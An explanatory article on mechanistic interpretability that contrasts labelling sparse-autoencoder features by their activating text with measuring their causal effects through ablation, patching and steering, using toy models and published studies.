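# Causal and correlational interpretation of features in language models

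## Two questions about a feature: what activates it and what it changes

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To do this, it computes with long lists of numbers that people can't interpret just by looking at them. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to translate those numbers into understandable parts and find out what each part does. Much of this work breaks the model's internal activity into units called features. Researchers usually name a feature after the text that activates it, so one that is active on passages about the Golden Gate Bridge is called the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

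A name based on the text that activates a feature describes when the feature is active. What the feature changes in the model's later computation and output is a separate question. The two answers often agree, but when they differ, a name that accurately describes the activating text will mislead anyone who wants to predict or alter what the model does.

### From text to logits

A model first cuts text into *tokens*, which are whole words if the words are common and fragments if they are rare. Pythia-70M, a small open model built for research, has a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. It looks up each token in a table and gets a vector of 512 numbers. That vector starts the *residual stream* at the token's position, a running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. Pythia-70M has six layers, each with two parts. The attention part copies information from earlier positions to later ones, and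 nothing else in the model moves information between positions. The other part, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. In the notation of Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, layer ℓ adds an attention output O and an MLP output m to the stream r at position j:

r_j^ℓ = r_j^(ℓ−1) + O_j^ℓ + m_j^ℓ

After the last layer, a matrix called the *unembedding* turns the stream at the final position into one score, or *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. A fixed formula, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities. To continue "The man I saw yesterday" correctly, the model has to give "is" a higher logit than "are". Information about "man" must therefore reach the position of "yesterday" and shift the stream there.

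Many neurons, the individual numbers inside a network that would be the obvious units to study, have no single meaning. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They looked for something these images share and found nothing. Such *polysemantic* neurons make a computation hard to trace because, if one neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections.

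Part of the explanation is geometric. An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many that are almost perpendicular. A network can therefore store more patterns than it has neurons if the patterns rarely occur together. Olah and colleagues call this *superposition* and found an example in InceptionV1, where a clean car detector in one layer feeds several neurons in the next that mostly detect dogs. Solinsky and Pakhomov make the more basic point that a model can represent the same concepts in different coordinates. It might store "noun", "singular" and "animal" as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), or as (0.5, −3, 2), (1.5, 7, 4) and (6, −2.5, 1). If only linear steps follow, adjusting the later weights can keep the outputs exactly the same. In the second version, every concept affects every coordinate, so an observer learns very little from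 watching just one. The non-linear steps in real networks concentrate some of the meaning in single neurons, but not all of it.

### Sparse autoencoders

If the meaningful directions do not line up with the neurons, one has to look for them. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that researchers train for this purpose. It takes a vector x of the model's activations and rebuilds it from a small number of active features. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, write the two steps as

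z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

Here z is a list with one entry per feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. The function σ keeps most entries of z at zero. One common choice, TopK, keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and x̂. z is much longer than x (Anthropic trained an SAE with 34 million features on its model Claude 3 Sonnet), but typically only a few dozen entries are above zero at any one token.

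In the equations, each feature has an encoder column, which *reads* from the stream, and a decoder row, which *writes* to the rebuilt vector. To compute entry i of z, the SAE takes the dot product of x with column i of W_enc and adds a bias, so the encoder column determines how strongly the feature responds to what is already in the stream. To rebuild x, the SAE multiplies z_i by row i of W_dec and adds the result to the total, so the decoder row is the direction the feature contributes when it is active. Setting z_i to zero only subtracts z_i times the decoder row from the rebuilt vector. Earlier work mostly identified a feature with its decoder row alone. Liu and Deng treat it as the pair, arguing that either one can carry a readable signal without the other.

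A *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT) is a sparse replacement for a model's MLP layers. Its features are trained to approximate the computation those layers perform, whereas an SAE's features reconstruct the model's activations. Each CLT feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones.

After training, a feature is identified only by a number. To interpret it, researchers usually run a large body of text through the model, collect the snippets on which the feature is most active (its *activating examples*), and have a person or another language model summarise what they share. Liu and Deng call this kind of interpretation correlational because an SAE is trained to reconstruct activations, so it can learn a feature for a direction simply because that direction is present in x often enough. The activating examples don't show whether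 any later layer responds to that direction.

### Three claims about a feature

Three statements are easy to run together when one says that a model has "a feature for" something:

1. The feature is active when X is present.
2. Changing the feature can change Y.
3. The model uses the feature to produce Y on ordinary text.

Activating examples can show that X is present when a feature is active, but they provide no evidence about Y, the feature's effect, unless one assumes that a feature active on X must also have a function related to X.

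To show that changing a feature can change Y, researchers have to intervene on the feature and compare the outputs. They can set its activation to zero (*ablation*), turn it up or down (*steering*), or give it the value it takes on a different input (*activation patching*). In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an automated system that describes both the text that activates a feature and the tokens whose logits rise when the system intervenes on it. One feature in the model Gemma-2-2B responds to tourism, and intervening on it promotes Malibu, Kauai and Puglia. Another responds to the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". Among 215 features for which both descriptions passed the system's tests, the two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7%. That figure depends on how finely one divides meanings, since tourism and Malibu count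 as different. Liu and colleagues failed to establish any connection between the two descriptions for only about 7% of the features. Still, knowing only that the first feature responds to tourism would not be enough to predict which place names it promotes.

Showing that the model uses a feature on ordinary text requires more evidence. An intervention can push a feature to a strength it never reaches on its own, or activate it in a sentence where it would otherwise be inactive. The output may then change a great deal even if the feature contributes almost nothing without the intervention. The evidence has to show that Y depends on the feature at its natural strength, in text where it is naturally active.

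### Two features with the same activating examples

A toy model makes the gap concrete. Its stream holds three numbers, and it chooses between two next words, "is" and "are". The first two numbers are 2 on every plural noun and 0 on every other word, while the third is always 1. After the prompt "The keys" the stream is therefore x = (2, 2, 1). The unembedding computes

logit of "are" = 1.5 × first number

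logit of "is" = 2 × third number

so "are" scores 3, "is" scores 2, and the model answers "are" with a probability of 73%.

An SAE for this stream has two features. Feature A's encoder column and decoder row are both (1, 0, 0), so it reads and writes the first number. Feature B's are both (0, 1, 0), so it reads and writes the second. Let σ keep positive values and set negative ones to zero, and let b_enc be zero and b_dec be (0, 0, 1). At "keys" both features have an activation of 2, and the SAE reconstructs the stream exactly: 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 1) = (2, 2, 1). The table shows the result of ablating each feature in turn.

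| | Stream at "keys" | Logit of "are" | Logit of "is" | Probability of "are" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | (2, 2, 1) | 3 | 2 | 73% | are |
| Without A | (0, 2, 1) | 0 | 2 | 12% | is |
| Without B | (2, 0, 1) | 3 | 2 | 73% | are |

If we rank every word in a large corpus by A's activation and then by B's, the two lists are identical, including the activation values, and "plural noun" is an accurate label for both features. Neither a bigger corpus nor a better summary of the examples would distinguish A from B. They differ in the unembedding, which multiplies A's direction by 1.5 and B's by zero when it scores "are".

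Steering a feature can change a model's output even if the model doesn't use the feature that way on ordinary text. To show this, we can add a fourth number to the stream, which feature C reads and writes, and add 0.3 times that number to the logit of "are". On ordinary text, C is active only on words for lighting, and never above 1. After "The lamp", the stream is (0, 0, 1, 1), "are" scores 0.3, "is" scores 2, and the model correctly answers "is". Steering C up to 10 raises the score of "are" to 3, which flips the answer. The experiment correctly shows that C can make the model say "are". But at its natural strength C adds only 0.3 to that logit when the gap is 2, so it would be a mistake to call C the model's plural-verb feature.

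A trained SAE would probably merge the toy's A and B, because a single feature writing (1, 1, 0) reconstructs the same vectors with one active unit instead of two. Features in real models overlap less perfectly, but some still activate on a property without affecting the output being studied. Solinsky and Pakhomov, who studied how Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects, found that more features activate on plural nouns than affect the verb when altered. The features that don't affect the verb may still have other effects. In the toy, B might help a later layer choose between "this" and "these". In a real model, two features can also carry the same information, so that removing either one changes nothing while the other remains.

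Liu and Deng ran a comparison similar to the toy one on two larger models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They picked features whose decoder rows point towards a coherent group of output tokens, and paired each with another feature from the same layer, matched in norm, that fires at the same position of the same prompt. Then they ablated each feature and measured the logit of the token that the first feature should promote most. Depending on the layer, removing the first feature moved that logit more than removing its partner in 88 to 100% of pairs. The median changes were 0.8 to 7.1 for the chosen features and 0.02 to 0.13 for their partners. The token was picked to suit the first feature, so the partner may have large effects elsewhere. But the comparison shows that we can't infer that a feature affects a given word just because it is active right before it.

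Features with similar labels may also represent different concepts. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a search that began with one feature for "mentions of coffee and related terms" and found many others with similar descriptions, some within a single layer. If these features all represented one concept, they should activate on similar inputs and have similar effects when used for steering. Differences in either would cast doubt on the shared label.

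### Receptive fields and projective fields

Neuroscientists faced this problem decades before anyone trained an SAE. In 1962 Hubel and Wiesel reported that neurons in the cat's visual cortex respond better to oriented bars and edges than to spots of light, and many researchers concluded that the function of these cells was to find the boundaries of objects. They inferred a cell's function from its *receptive field*, the pattern of input that drives it, just as researchers infer a feature's label from the examples that activate it.

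Sejnowski and Lehky (1987), in *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing*, course notes for a neuroscience meeting, describe a small artificial network that casts doubt on inferring what a unit does from what activates it. They trained the network, which had 122 input units, 27 hidden units and 24 output units, on 2,000 images of smoothly curved, shaded surfaces to work out how sharply each surface curved and in which direction. After about 40,000 presentations, its outputs correlated at 0.9 with the correct values. Most of the hidden units had developed oriented receptive fields much like those of cells in the cortex. By the usual reasoning they were edge detectors, but the training images contained no sharp boundaries.

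The units' roles became clear from their outgoing connections. Some fed the output units for the direction of greatest curvature. Others separated convex surfaces from concave ones, and a few carried information about the ratio between the two principal curvatures. Sejnowski and Lehky proposed calling this outgoing pattern the *projective field* and argued that it supplies the information missing from the receptive field. The version published in *Nature* a year later, *Network model of shape-from-shading* (Lehky and Sejnowski, 1988), defines the projective field as a neuron's connections to neurons at later stages of processing. It concludes that receptive fields alone are a poor basis for deducing function.

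The network shows that one receptive field is compatible with at least two functions. It does not prove that real cortical cells compute curvature, which its makers suggested only as a possibility worth testing. The experimenters could read each hidden unit's contribution directly from the weights, because they had designed the output code themselves and only one layer of connections separated the hidden units from the output. This is harder in a language model, where a feature's influence may pass through dozens of layers whose code nobody designed.

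In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues brought the same kind of evidence to modern networks. Their main example is a family of neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curves in different orientations, and they give seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Four concern the input. The neurons fire on photographs that contain curves, on artificial drawings of curves, and in the expected order as an image rotates. When a program adjusts an image to make one of them fire as strongly as possible, the image fills with curves. This last result is causal evidence, because the program adjusts the image according to its effect on the neuron. But it only shows what activates the neuron, and the neuron's projective field could still differ from what we would expect of a curve detector.

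The other three arguments come from the weights. One traces how earlier neurons build the curve detector, and another replaces its weights with hand-set ones that closely imitate the original. The third concerns the curve detectors' *clients*, which is Olah and colleagues' term for the later neurons that rely on them. These neurons respond to circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, and they use the curve detectors as one would expect. Downstream use here helps to establish what the feature is, as well as what it does. However, the argument rests on reading connections, and Olah and colleagues do not report removing the curve detectors to see whether the circle detectors fail. They do say that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights are edited. For a circuit in the same network that recognises dog heads, they left that test to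 a later article.

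## What activating examples show and where they mislead

An SAE can have millions of features, far more than people could label by hand, so researchers have a second language model do most of the labelling. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), applying it to neurons rather than SAE features. GPT-4 read snippets of text on which a neuron in the older model GPT-2 XL was active and wrote a short explanation. It then used the explanation to predict how active the neuron would be at each token of a snippet. The explanation's score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. OpenAI reported that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly, which is unsurprising because neurons often have several unrelated meanings.

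### How a feature gets its label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted the method to SAE features. They ran 10 million tokens of text through a model and recorded where each feature was active. They then asked Llama 3.1 70B to describe each feature from 40 snippets of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. The snippets for one feature included "circle back", "forced to retreat" and "regression". Llama described the feature as prepositions and verbs for movement or change, often a return or reversal.

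Paulo and colleagues score a description by treating it as a classifier. A typical SAE feature is active in fewer than 0.01% of contexts, so separating active from inactive text matters more than predicting exact activation strengths. In *detection*, a scorer model uses the description to predict which of several snippets activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each snippet are marked, and the scorer predicts whether they are the ones that activate the feature. A description that names the right words but omits the context they need can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Another score uses the description as a search query for activating snippets, and a fourth measures how much the description helps a language model predict those snippets.

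Descriptions written from activating examples are useful but incomplete. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median accuracy of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing. Average precision was 0.85, so when the scorer predicted that a feature would be active, it was usually right. Average recall was only 0.64, so the scorer missed about a third of the cases where the feature was active. This happens because the describing model sees mostly the strongest examples, while the test also includes weaker ones.

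Showing the describing model a wider range of examples helps only up to a point. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based on the top examples alone are concise and accurate for those examples but miss much of what else activates the feature. Sampling evenly from every tenth of the activation range can produce a description too broad to mean much. The choice of corpus also affects how many features have any examples. In an SAE with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features in an average layer never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with only 1% on text closer to the SAE's training data.

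Some newer systems revise a feature's description repeatedly instead of writing it once. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), an agent built on a language model generates hypotheses about what a feature in Gemma-2-2B represents, then refines and ranks them. This can correct a careless label, but the improved label still describes only what activates the feature.

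### What a high score establishes

A high score shows that the description predicts when the feature is active on text like the test text. Researchers rely on this evidence partly because it is cheap. In 2024 EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, estimated that interpreting 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. The evidence also comes from the model processing real text, whereas interventions can put the model in states it would not otherwise reach.

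Activations also show where a feature can have an effect, because an inactive feature adds nothing to the model's computation. If the Golden Gate Bridge feature is inactive at every token of a recipe, it doesn't affect how the model continues that recipe. If it is active at one token, its effect may appear only at later tokens, because attention can carry it there. Checking activations therefore greatly narrows the search for a feature's effects before anyone runs an intervention. This requires the recorded activations, since a label with a recall of 0.64 is a much weaker guide to where the feature is inactive.

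The score doesn't measure what the feature does once it is active. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested activation and causal effect separately for GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons. They first checked whether each neuron was active on all and only the text that its explanation picked out. Among the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 rated as well explained, precision was just 0.64. They then intervened on the neurons to test whether the neurons controlled the model's use of the concept, and found little to no causal effect even for the most confident explanations.

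Those were neurons with poor explanations, so the result leaves open whether accurate labels for SAE features would do better. Some SAE features are also hard to label from their inputs because their outputs are simpler to describe. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation but has no simple input description. Its detection score was 0.6. Such cases are one reason to describe features by their effect on the output.

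### Text that should activate a feature but doesn't

Activating examples show only the text on which a feature fired. Even if every example for a feature is a harmful request, the feature may fire on only some harmful requests. An experiment on the feature would then show how the model handles those requests, but little about how it handles the others.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often this happens in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. A feature's *sensitivity* is the probability that it activates on new text similar to its activating examples. To estimate it, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating examples and asked for ten new texts of the same kind, then counted how many activated the feature. For a watermelon feature, the new texts would mention watermelons in other settings. They left the feature's description out of the prompt so that a bad description couldn't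 make a sensitive feature look insensitive.

They applied the test to an SAE with about a million features for Gemma-2-2B. Of 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. To check whether GPT-4.1-mini had written unsuitable texts, human judges compared 62 texts that had failed to activate their features with real activating examples, without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% for genuine activating text. So the features had mostly failed to activate on suitable texts.

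By these figures, about 6% of well-labelled features have a serious gap, so most respond to the text one would expect. But Tian and colleagues had to exclude 79% of the features in the million-feature SAEs, because they activated too rarely or stopped activating when the surrounding text was cut short. Nobody knows whether the excluded features are better or worse. Larger SAEs also do worse on average, with sensitivity between 0.92 and 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million.

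One well-understood cause of such gaps is absorption, in which a more specific feature fires in place of a general one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied features for the first letter of a word in Gemma-2-2B. In an SAE for layer 3, feature 6510 appears to mean "starts with S". It fires on most words that begin with S but not on "short", even though the model can spell the word. Feature 1085 fires there instead, and its activating examples are all variants of "short".

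Chanin and colleagues call this *feature absorption*: a general feature fails to fire on particular cases because a more specific feature has taken over its direction. It follows from the way researchers train SAEs. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for "short", both of length one and perpendicular to each other. At the word "short", the SAE has to rebuild s + w. It has two ways to do so:

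| | Features active at "short" | What they write | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | "starts with S" and "short" | s, and w | 2 |
| With absorption | "short" only | (s + w)/√2, scaled by √2 | 1.41 |

Because "short" always starts with S, an SAE can rebuild the vector exactly by activating either separate features for "short" and "starts with S" or one feature that covers both. Using one feature for both, called absorption, needs one active feature instead of two and a smaller sum of activations, so a training objective that rewards sparsity favours it. In a toy model with four known features, Chanin and colleagues found that the SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another.

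They also confirmed that feature 1085 supplies the "starts with S" information in the real model. They gave the model prompts that ask for a word's first letter, ablated each active feature at "short", and measured the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the others. Ablating 1085 had a far larger effect than ablating any other feature. After they removed the part of 1085's direction that lines up with "starts with S", ablating the remainder had no significant effect.

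Here the activating examples mislead about the effects of both features. Ablating feature 6510 at "short" would produce no change, so a researcher might conclude that the model wasn't using the word's first letter. The label of feature 1085 gives no reason to expect it to affect spelling.

In 2024, Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of open-source ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their count is conservative because it includes only cases where the general feature does not activate at all and a single other feature dominates. Tian and colleagues treat absorption as a special case of low sensitivity. In 2025, they found that sensitivity fell as SAEs got larger in all seven types they compared, including Matryoshka SAEs, which were designed to scale better.

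### Part-of-speech features with no effect on the next word

Absorption hides an effect by moving it to a different feature. A feature can also fire on exactly the right text and still have no visible effect. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) looked for such features in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*. They trained small two-layer transformers on artificial languages whose rules they had written, so they could be sure of the labels. One language was a fragment of English with ten words for each of six parts of speech, in which every adjective comes directly before a noun. The transformer trained on it produced grammatical sentences more than 99% of the time.

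SAEs trained on the output of the first layer contained features for several parts of speech. Menon and colleagues checked each label by correlating the feature's activation with the true part of speech. The labels fit very well, with correlations of 0.985 for adjectives, 0.964 for verbs and 0.999 for adverbs.

Given the grammar, raising the adjective feature should produce more nouns if the transformer uses that feature to choose the next word. Menon and colleagues had the transformer write sentences while they held the feature at a fixed value at every token. They tried 11 values from the negative of the feature's maximum to its maximum, including zero, which ablates the feature. The mix of parts of speech and the share of grammatical sentences barely changed. The features for other parts of speech gave the same result.

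The failure was even clearer in a language of arithmetic expressions. One feature was active when a sequence needed exactly one more expression to be complete, with a correlation of 0.972. If the transformer had used this feature to determine when to stop, changing it should have changed how much the transformer generated. In the reported examples, the transformer added exactly the 1, 2, 4 or 8 expressions each sequence needed, whether the feature was set to zero or to either extreme.

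The transformer may still have used the information in these features. The SAE with the 0.985 adjective feature kept 128 of its 1,024 features active at every token, which is a lot for a vector of 128 numbers, and other active features may have carried the same information. The experiment shows that this feature alone doesn't control the next word, but not whether the feature is unused or redundant.

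Menon and colleagues then changed the SAE's training so that it would learn features with predictable effects. They added a third term, the *causal loss*, to the usual terms for reconstruction and sparsity:

L = L_recon + α L_sparse + β L_caus

The new term compares two tokens from the same sequence. Let l₁ and l₂ be the lists of feature activations at the two tokens, and let g be everything that turns such a list into logits: the SAE's decoder, the transformer's second layer and the unembedding. For a random number λ between 0 and 1,

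L_caus = MSE( g(λl₁ + (1 − λ)l₂), λg(l₁) + (1 − λ)g(l₂) )

where MSE is the mean squared difference. If λ is 0.5, for example, feature activations halfway between the two tokens should produce logits halfway between theirs. The second token is always the one whose feature activations are closest to those of the first, so the loss rewards features for which even small changes have an orderly effect.

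SAEs trained with the causal loss again had features that correlated with adjectives, verbs and adverbs, and these features had the effects the grammar predicts. Raising an adjective feature increased the share of nouns. Raising a verb feature reduced the share of verbs, since a verb can't follow another verb in this language. The causal loss shapes only the SAE, so the transformer must already have learned that nouns follow adjectives in order to write grammatical sentences. The ordinary SAE had found a direction that tracks adjectives very well, but not one that could be used to change what comes next.

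The method has its own bias toward features whose effect on the logits is close to linear, and attention is far from linear. The three parts of speech it found are the ones whose possible next words are the same everywhere in a sentence. What can follow a noun depends on whether the noun is a subject or an object, so the transformer has to attend to earlier words, and the method found no noun features. It found no interpretable features at all in the artificial languages that depend on counting or matching brackets. Strong interventions also made many of the English sentences ungrammatical. Menon and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept, which seems right.

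They expected the underlying problem to appear in larger models too. Two results from 2026 partly support this: Liu and Deng's matched pairs, and the plural-noun features in Pythia-70M that don't affect the verb. However, both results concern only particular outputs.

### Steering effects that the label does not predict

A feature's label often predicts what steering will do. When Anthropic turned up the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model talked about the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) then measured the effects of steering 29 features related to social bias and political views, one at a time, using multiple-choice tests. It kept steering strengths between −5 and 5 on its scale, a range in which the model's general knowledge scores stayed mostly intact.

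Several features did what their labels suggest. Steering the "pro-life and anti-abortion stance" feature from −5 to 5 raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%. But the same feature also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the feature about immigration raised it by only 3.9%. A feature labelled "gender bias awareness" increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%, although its label might suggest a decrease. The label means only that the feature fires on discussions of gender bias, not that steering it will change bias in a particular direction.

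Anthropic concluded that there is "no inherent reason" for a feature's activating text to match its effect on the output. Even so, these labels may still have been right. Opposition to abortion and opposition to immigration often go together in political writing, and a model that has learned this may shift on both when pushed towards one. In a preliminary comparison, changing the prompt instead of steering a feature produced off-target effects of a similar size. If that result holds, some of the off-target effects come from how the model associates topics, and would occur even when steering a perfectly labelled feature.

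The pro-life feature doesn't appear to fire in text about immigration, so the 21.6% measures the effect of forcing it on, not its effect in ordinary use. The experiment covered only 29 of millions of features, and sampling ten answers per question left some noise in the results.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, studied the same kind of spillover with tighter control over the labels. They generated sentences with known properties, namely voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. A typical sentence is active, present-tense, positive and about science. They could choose how strongly any two properties were correlated in their SAEs' training data. The language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, stayed fixed.

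The first tests used standard measures of *disentanglement*, which compare activations with labels to test how cleanly features separate concepts. The SAEs did well. Most features responded to only one concept, and simple classifiers could recover every concept from the features. But each concept was spread over many features, with at least ten needed before adding more made little difference. From these scores, one would expect steering a feature to affect only its own concept.

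To test this, Mueller and colleagues steered one feature for each value of a concept, such as positive sentiment, and used classifiers on the model's last layer to measure what changed. They define *selectivity* roughly as

selectivity = (change in the target concept) / (sum of the changes in unrelated concepts)

taking the size of each change in log probability and ignoring its sign. A perfectly selective feature would have almost nothing in the denominator and a very high score. When the concepts were nearly uncorrelated in the SAE's training data, mean selectivity was between 0.27 and 0.33 in Pythia-70M and between 0.25 and 0.30 in Gemma-2-2B, depending on the type of SAE. So the unrelated concepts together moved about three or four times as much as the target. The denominator adds up several concepts, and the target usually did move in the expected direction. Some individual features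 did much better, with scores as high as 1.21 in Gemma-2-2B. But the disentanglement scores gave no warning that the average would be so low.

Steering two features at once changed a concept by almost exactly the sum of the changes from steering each one alone (R² between 0.93 and 1.00), so the spillover doesn't come from interference between features. Mueller and colleagues take this to mean that the features act on separate parts of the model's internal space. Each feature can still affect several concepts in the output, so showing that two features don't overlap inside the model is not enough to show that they have separate effects.

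This confirms Anthropic's observation in a setting where the labels are known to be correct. It also makes correlations in the SAE's training data a less likely explanation for the spillover, since the concepts were nearly uncorrelated there. But the language models were trained on ordinary text and may have learned associations from it, such as between subject area and sentiment. Each intervention also set a feature to five times the highest activation it had reached in the training data. At natural strengths, the spillover may be smaller or may affect the target and the other concepts in different proportions.

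Mueller and colleagues steered the features with the largest estimated effect on the classifier for a concept, rather than those whose activations best matched the concept. They did so because earlier research had found that the features that best detect a concept in the input often differ from those that control it in the output. The low selectivity was therefore measured on features chosen for their effects, and it would be surprising if features chosen by their activating examples did better.

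## How interventions measure a feature's effect

To find out what a feature does, a researcher can change its activation partway through a run, let the model finish, and compare the output with that of an unchanged run. Recording activations on more ordinary text can't replace this step, just as a bigger corpus couldn't separate features A and B in the toy model. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a general version of this in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Recordings show how the output varies only along the directions in which activations naturally vary. If an intervention moves the activation in some other direction, then without further assumptions about the model, the recordings are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign.

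### One intervention, step by step

Suppose feature i is active at "keys" in the prompt "The keys near the cabinet". To ablate it, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Run the model up to the SAE's layer and take the activation x at "keys".
2. Encode x to get z, the list of feature activations.
3. Change z_i to a new value z_i′, here zero, and leave the other entries alone.
4. Decode the edited list into a vector.
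5. Put that vector into the model in place of x and run the remaining layers.
6. Compare the logits at the final position with those of the unedited run, for example "are" minus "is".

Because the decoder is linear, step 3 changes the decoded vector by exactly (z_i′ − z_i)d_i, where d_i is the feature's decoder row. An ablation sets z_i′ to zero, so the change is −z_i d_i.

Step 4 introduces a complication, because an SAE never rebuilds x perfectly. Let e be the error, so that x = x̂ + e. The researcher can put either of two vectors back into the model:

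without the error: x̂ + (z_i′ − z_i)d_i

with the error: x + (z_i′ − z_i)d_i

If the intervention leaves out the SAE's reconstruction error, the fair comparison is with a run on the unedited reconstruction x̂. Suppose the logit difference is 3.3 in the intact model, 2.5 with x̂, and 2.1 with x̂ after the ablation. Ablating the feature causes a drop of 0.4, and the other 0.8 comes from the SAE's poor reconstruction. The drop from reconstruction can be large. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small should continue with "Mary". Reconstructions from SAEs trained on such prompts preserved the model's ability to choose the right name, but those from SAEs trained on general web text did not.

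If the researcher keeps the reconstruction error e, as Guo and colleagues do, the model's output stays the same when no feature is edited. But e may hold some of the same information as the feature, so ablating the feature would remove only part of that information. Makelov and colleagues check for this by replacing the activation with its average over all prompts, plus e. If the model can still do the task, the features were not necessary for it.

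The effect also depends on the token position. If the feature is active only at "keys", ablating it at the final position does nothing. Ablating it at "keys" also does little if attention copied the plural information to the final position in an earlier layer. A result of "no effect" therefore applies only to the layer and positions the researcher tested.

### Choosing the new activation

Ablation is one of several interventions that differ only in the value they give to z_i′.

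| Intervention | New activation | What a change in the output supports |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Necessity: the output depends on the feature being active here |
| Mean ablation | Its average over many prompts | Necessity: the output depends on how far the feature is from its average |
| Patching | Its value on another prompt | Sufficiency or necessity, depending on the direction of the patch |
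| Clamping | One fixed value at every chosen token | Sufficiency if the value is normal for such text, otherwise only a possible effect |
| Steering | The old value plus a chosen amount | Only a possible effect, if the result exceeds the feature's natural range |

Patching can test whether a feature's value is sufficient or necessary for a model's answer. For example, a researcher can run the prompt "The key near the cabinet" with the feature set to the value it has when the prompt says "keys". If the model switches from "is" to "are", changing the feature was sufficient to change the answer in that sentence, with the rest of the sentence unchanged. Setting the feature to its "key" value in the plural prompt tests whether the plural value was necessary for "are". A negative result is weaker evidence in both tests, because another feature may carry the same information.

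Ablation can also miss an effect that patching would reveal. Most of the noun-number features that Solinsky and Pakhomov found in Pythia-70M have high activations on plural nouns and low activations on singular ones. Ablating such a feature in a singular sentence changes little because its activation is already low, so a researcher has to raise the activation to see the feature's effect.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place these interventions on a single scale. They studied neurons and other directions taken from a model's weights, but the scale works for any unit with an activation. Let a be the unit's activation on a prompt, a′ its activation on a partner prompt with the opposite answer, and m the midpoint between them. Setting the activation to v is a *dose* of

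λ = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a)

A dose of 1 leaves the feature's activation unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint between its values on the two prompts, and −1 sets it to its value on the partner prompt. Suppose the activation is 6 on the plural prompt and 2 on the singular one. Zero ablation on the plural prompt is a dose of −2, which weakens the plural signal and overshoots the singular value. On the singular prompt it is a dose of +2, which exaggerates the singular signal by moving the activation further from its plural value.

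### Direct and total effect

After the edit, the researcher can either freeze the later layers or let them recompute their outputs from the edited residual stream. If they are frozen, every later attention and MLP layer adds the same output to the stream as in the unedited run, so the edit can reach the unembedding only through the residual stream. The resulting change in the model's output is the feature's *direct effect*. If the later layers recompute, the change is the *total effect*.

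Direct and total effects can rank features in opposite orders. In the toy model, the stream at "keys" is (2, 2, 1), feature A writes the first number, feature B writes the second, and "are" scores 1.5 times the first number. Suppose a later layer has two neurons. Neuron P adds half of the second number to the first, and neuron Q reduces the first number by three quarters of its original value. In the intact model the first number becomes 2 + 1 − 1.5 = 1.5, so "are" scores 2.25, still higher than the score of 2 for "is".

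| | First number, later layer frozen | Direct effect on "are" | First number, later layer free | Total effect on "are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate A | 0 + 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | −3 | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | −0.75 |
| Ablate B | 2 + 1 − 1.5 = 1.5 | 0 | 2 + 0 − 1.5 = 0.5 | −1.5 |

Feature A has a large direct effect, but neuron Q cancels three quarters of it. Feature B has no direct effect because it acts entirely through neuron P, yet its total effect is twice that of A.

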